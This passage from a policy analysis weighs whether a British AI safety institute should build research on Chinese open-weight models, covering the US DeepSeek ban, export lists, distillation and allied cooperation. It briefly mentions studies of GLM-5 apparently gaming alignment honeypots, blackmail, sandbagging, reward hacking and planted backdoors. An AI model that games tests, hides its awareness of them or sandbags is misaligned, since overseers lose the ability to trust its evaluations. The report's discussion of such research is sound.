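DHS's reasons mainly concern the service that DeepSeek runs. The company stores data in China, where the state can demand access to it. In a letter quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, Mullin warned that the data could give China "actionable intelligence" on Americans and government programmes. DHS also said the models might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is not evidence about the weights. The order still applies to the weights. DHS identified DeepSeek's free open-source models as a threat, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

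An agency can ask DHS to exempt it, waive particular duties or allow more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the request must name the product, give a reason such as a mission-critical function, and describe other steps to reduce the risk. Requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue, by 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public. CyberScoop instead reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. If so, a federal laboratory that wants to start work on DeepSeek now could still apply.

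The civilian order does not name Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot AI, and it excludes national security systems. Crowell & Moring reports, however, that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Those orders are narrower than the civilian order, the only one that covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations. Private users may still run the models, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), such orders bind outside organisations only when they work as federal contractors or subcontractors.

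### Other American restrictions

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The law allows waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The list, created by Section 1260H of an earlier defence law, had few practical effects at first, but later laws tied procurement restrictions to it. These restrictions bar the Pentagon, for example, from giving contracts to companies that hire lobbyists who also represent a listed firm, but neither they nor the listing itself stops researchers from downloading Qwen.

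In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to a different list, the Entity List, for helping to modernise China's military. The department can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone sending Z.ai goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, even if they send it from Britain. Receiving something from Z.ai needs no licence, and the export rules do not cover published research. AISI could therefore download GLM-5 and publish its blackmail studies more than a year after the listing. It would need legal advice before privately helping Z.ai to fix the problem.

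A much broader contract clause, which the law firm McGuireWoods describes as proposed, would let contractors use only "American AI systems". Thompson Hine's *government increases compliance obligations for contractors* explains that the ban would extend to any AI component that a non-US entity makes, develops or controls. The clause would exclude France's Mistral and Switzerland's Apertus as well as Qwen. A contractor that fine-tuned Olmo might have to ask whether training text written by a Chinese model counts as a component.

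Two House committees want to ban every Chinese developer's models from government systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China published their report in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. It makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees also propose an American open-weight initiative that would offer public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. For alignment researchers the initiative could matter more than the ban, because it might produce a Western substitute for the largest Chinese models.

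The recommendations are not law, and both committee chairs are Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, so other members will run the committees from January. The idea may survive, because a similar 2025 bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, had sponsors from both parties. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported at the time that the need for research exceptions complicated such bans.

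| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Chinese developers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | In force | Civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek |
| War Department and intelligence orders | In force | Defence and intelligence bodies | DeepSeek |
| Defence law for 2026 | In force | The Pentagon and its contractors | DeepSeek and High-Flyer by name |
| 1260H list | In force | Mainly the Pentagon and its contractors | Alibaba, Baidu and others |
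| Entity List | In force | Anyone sending items covered by US export rules | Z.ai and others |
| "American AI systems" clause | Published as a proposal | Federal contractors | All |
| House committees' ban | Recommendation | Federal agencies and contractors | All |

A ban on private use would be harder to pass. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says such a ban could violate the constitutional protection of speech, since the models are freely available online. He considers procurement rules more workable. American universities can therefore expect to keep access to Chinese weights for work outside federal contracts, even if government laboratories lose it.

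### The British position

Britain has no counterpart to the DeepSeek order. The government does not appear to have published any rule on whether public researchers may use Chinese weights.

The nearest British measures deal with different problems. In 2023 ministers banned TikTok from government devices because of the data the app could collect, but a model on an institute's own machine collects no data for its developer. The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers exclude a supplier on national security grounds, but an institute that downloads free weights isn't buying anything.

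Practice is a better guide to what is permitted. AISI sits inside a government department and has published work on GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and several generations of Qwen under its own name, so its department evidently tolerates such research. This tolerance is less secure than a written rule, because a minister could end the practice with an internal instruction. A new researcher also has no public document telling her which models she may use or what precautions she must take.

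### Hard cases under the DeepSeek order

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" has no settled technical meaning. On a narrow reading, it covers products that run DeepSeek's weights, altered or not. On a wide reading, it covers anything made using a DeepSeek model, including another model trained on DeepSeek's answers. The table shows how both readings apply to models that a civilian agency might have on its computers.

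| Model | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on a machine with no network | Remove | Remove |
| DeepSeek's own Llama model, trained on R1's answers | Remove | Remove |
| Another company's Llama model, trained on R1's answers | Keep | Remove |
| Olmo 3 Think | Keep | Remove |
| Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of pretraining | Keep | Probably keep |
| Qwen, GLM or Kimi | Keep | Keep, unless the developer used DeepSeek's answers |

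The DHS order applies to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, yet testing DeepSeek is part of CAISI's job. Its September 2025 evaluation followed a directive in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). Commerce had banned DeepSeek on government devices months earlier, so the departmental ban did not prevent controlled tests. The DHS order is stricter, because it seems to allow use only with an approved exception. CAISI would have a strong case for one, but whether it has applied is not public. It could not hire an American contractor to run the tests, because contractors may not use DeepSeek products in civilian agency work either. UK AISI could run them and share the results.

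The ban still applies to a computer that is off the network, even though disconnecting it removes DHS's main reason for the ban. Federal law counts a computer as information technology whether or not it is connected, and the removal clause that Wiley quotes makes no exception for isolated machines. Isolation would help with a request for an exception, because the agency has to explain how it will reduce the risk.

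It matters who trained a Llama model on DeepSeek's outputs. DeepSeek itself released the 70B Llama version of R1 that CrowdStrike tested, so that model is a DeepSeek product even though its original weights came from Meta. If an American company trains Llama on R1's answers, only the third-party clause could apply. Most of DHS's reasons would not apply to that model, since it sends no data to China and contains none of DeepSeek's code. But MeriTalk reports that DHS also warned of biased and harmful content, and the Llama model CrowdStrike tested had picked up R1's reactions to political triggers, so the wide reading has some logic.

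Olmo 3 illustrates the consequences of that reading. Ai2's technical report confirms that the example answers used to train Olmo 3 Think include text from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The finished base model was also trained on reasoning written by Chinese models, during mid-training. To avoid any deliberate use of text from Chinese models, an agency would have to start from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, and even that checkpoint may have been trained on some DeepSeek text from the web.

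The US National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, helps pay for Olmo. If the wide reading were right, one part of the government would be funding a model that the rest had to delete. DHS probably did not intend this, and the narrow reading is more plausible. A cautious government lawyer might still ask for written confirmation. She could check how much DeepSeek text went into Olmo, because Ai2 publishes the training data, but no outsider can tell how much went into Llama 4 or gpt-oss.

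### Distillation from American models

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were also building on American models, by distilling the leading ones on an industrial scale. According to ExecutiveGov, the six companies they named include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make the four leading Chinese model families. The agencies thought that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China denies the accusation.

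Distillation is a common technique, and the dispute is about whether the model's developer permits it. The House committees investigating Chinese AI firms accept that it can be legitimate, according to their announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The committees object to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks that hide users' identities, and breaches of the American companies' terms. Ai2 did not need any of these to train on outputs from R1 and QwQ, because both models' licences allow it.

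US sanctions on the Chinese developers could make their models harder for researchers to use. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that could lead to sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law. These could go much further than the Entity List, because that law lets the president forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Companies that host models or share research tools might then drop GLM or Kimi as a precaution, even if the sanctions didn't clearly cover published weights. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first.

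The accusation also affects how to interpret experiments. If GLM-5 learned partly from Claude's answers, it may have picked up some of the ways Claude responds when it suspects a test. That would make GLM-5 a better stand-in for Claude for researchers without access to Claude's weights, but it would also make agreement between the two models less informative. AISI's control vectors affected GLM-5 in a way that Anthropic had not seen in its own models, so GLM-5 picked up Claude's behaviour only in part, if at all.

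### Testing a model and building on one

An institute that wants to assess a Chinese model has to test that model, because an experiment on Olmo, for example, cannot show how easily an attacker could hijack GLM.

The case for such tests gets stronger as more people use Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites the House report's figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through it went to open-weight models, and most of those to Chinese ones, so Chinese models handled more than 30% of this traffic. That share is probably higher than in the economy as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices. On the other hand, the committees point out that its records don't include people who run the models privately.

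Research programmes usually use a Chinese model as a proxy. AISI used GLM-5 to check a method, not because British companies were about to deploy it. A model's popularity is therefore a weak argument for using it this way. The team has to show that the model offers something the alternatives lack, such as GLM-5's apparent gaming of tests.

Many projects fall between the two. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on a wide range of open-weight models but made all their new model organisms from Qwen. One such experiment commits an institute to very little, but the commitment grows as its researchers write tools for the same model family, compare new results with earlier ones from that family and train new staff to work with it.

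An opponent of building on Chinese models could argue that it would make the programme depend on companies in a rival state, reduce public trust in its results, prevent allies with stricter rules from sharing its work, and lend the models credibility. On this view, the institute should use a Western or fully open model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

### Dependence

The House committees believe that Beijing wants to turn its technical gains into "long-term dependence" abroad. Cursor, an American coding service they investigated, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 but told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint.

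A research institute is in a better position than Cursor, because it has no customers waiting for the next version and its downloaded copy keeps working. The main danger is that its methods may end up working on only one model family. If its probes, training settings and comparison results all come from work on Qwen, and Alibaba stops publishing weights, the institute can still repeat its old experiments but has to start again on any newer model.

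Singapore has shown one way to limit this. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 released one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 was an obvious candidate because Alibaba had trained it on 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore had published a Gemma version of the same generation only months before, although press reports described the Qwen release as a switch from American to Chinese technology. Most of the value lay in AI Singapore's own regional data and tests, which it could apply to either model.

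An alignment team can do the same by repeating its main experiments on Olmo, which takes little effort and makes a government programme less dependent on Chinese models. This does not help when Olmo lacks the behaviour being studied. Those studies still depend on the Chinese models, and the institute can only save its copies and hope that a Western developer releases a comparable model.

Uren thinks the larger problem is that American developers may be unable to compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper. He argues that the United States should support its own open-weight models instead of only obstructing China's. The same applies to research, since a rule against Chinese weights does not create a Western model of GLM-5's size and behaviour.

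### Public trust and the South Korean dispute

There is little direct evidence on whether people trust safety research less when it uses a Chinese model, but South Korea's experience shows how quickly a model's origins can become a public issue. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, The Korea Times reports. That summer the government chose five teams to develop national AI models that would not depend on foreign ones.

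In January 2026 the head of another company, Sionic AI, claimed that one of the teams, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, which keep internal signals at a steady scale. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

This was weak evidence, because such weights look alike even in unrelated models. Developers usually start them all at 1, and training moves them only moderately. If two independent lists have the same average μ and the same standard deviation σ, their expected cosine similarity is about

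μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²).

With σ at a tenth of μ, this gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. Two models with no common ancestry could therefore look almost identical on this measure. Upstage resolved the dispute by showing its training logs and intermediate checkpoints to outside experts, and its accuser apologised. A company that had kept only its final weights would have had much more difficulty clearing itself.

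Another team, Naver Cloud, acknowledged that its model used an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The encoder turns pictures into numbers that the language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard, replaceable part and that the core of the model was its own. The science ministry still dropped Naver from the programme that month because the model did not meet its independence requirement.

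Naver ran into difficulty because the programme had promised a national model. An alignment institute makes no such promise, and it can name its starting model in the title of the paper. AISI has been open about GLM-5, Kimi and Qwen, and this has not caused a comparable dispute in Britain. Trust would be at much greater risk if a journalist discovered an undisclosed Chinese model behind a public safety claim. Disclosure should include any models whose outputs were used to train the starting model, since readers told that a study used Olmo would not guess that Olmo was trained on outputs from DeepSeek.

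Good security practice can also help manage the risks of Chinese models. DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses them, told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. If an institute publishes the hash of its starting model, others can confirm that they are studying the same weights. Uren found the committees vague about specific dangers. They warn that ordinary tests may miss security problems in Chinese models, which he says is probably true of any AI system.

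### Cooperation with allies

Two institutes that work closely together may be unable to share models if their rules differ. If AISI made its next sandbagging model from DeepSeek V4 Pro and published the weights, CAISI researchers could read the paper but would need an exception to load the model on their own computers, because it would be a third-party product containing DeepSeek's weights. The present order does not create this problem for model organisms made from Qwen or GLM, but the House committees' proposal would if Congress adopted it.

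AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, so cooperation on Chinese models is possible. But they were testing the model itself, and even a strict American rule against using Chinese models would probably have to allow that in some form. An exception for a shared research programme built on Chinese models would be harder to justify, since officials could ask why it did not use gpt-oss.

AISI can keep most of the benefit by publishing its training examples and settings along with the altered weights, as it did for its reward-hacking study. An American team could then use the examples and settings to train Olmo or gpt-oss. But if a DeepSeek model generated the examples, the wide reading of the order might cover the resulting model too. The simplest precaution is to avoid starting from DeepSeek models or generating training data with them in work that AISI plans to share with American agencies.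 AISI has little reason to prefer DeepSeek, because Qwen comes in more convenient sizes and GLM and Kimi are about as capable.

### Lending credibility to a rival's product

Governments use technical findings in arguments about national strength. MLex reports that when CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". If CAISI then built its own research on DeepSeek, a Chinese official could reasonably ask why American scientists preferred the model.

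For most alignment research, this worry is overstated. AISI announced its first GLM-5 study under the title *We found an open weight model that games alignment honeypots*, which is unlikely to promote Z.ai's model. A paper in which researchers make Qwen lie or underperform is not a recommendation of Qwen either.

Useful tools are more of a concern. If a state institute publishes good software for inspecting Qwen, other researchers have another reason to choose Qwen, and Alibaba gains from work that British taxpayers paid for. Downloading the weights sends the developer no data or money, but the developer can learn about its model's flaws for free from a published study. Z.ai could use AISI's findings to make GLM safer, which would benefit everyone who uses it, or to train a model whose awareness of tests is harder to detect. An American company could do the same after reading a study of gpt-oss,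 so this is a reason to think carefully about what to publish, whichever model the institute uses.

The case against building on Chinese models is convincing when another model would serve equally well. A team that wants to plant a backdoor in a 7B model gains little by choosing Qwen over Olmo, apart from easier comparison with earlier papers, and it takes on avoidable legal and political trouble. The argument fails for a study like the one on GLM-5. If AISI had ruled out Chinese weights, it would have had to ask an American company for access to a closed model. It would still have depended on someone else's consent, here that of a company whose models it is supposed to scrutinise.
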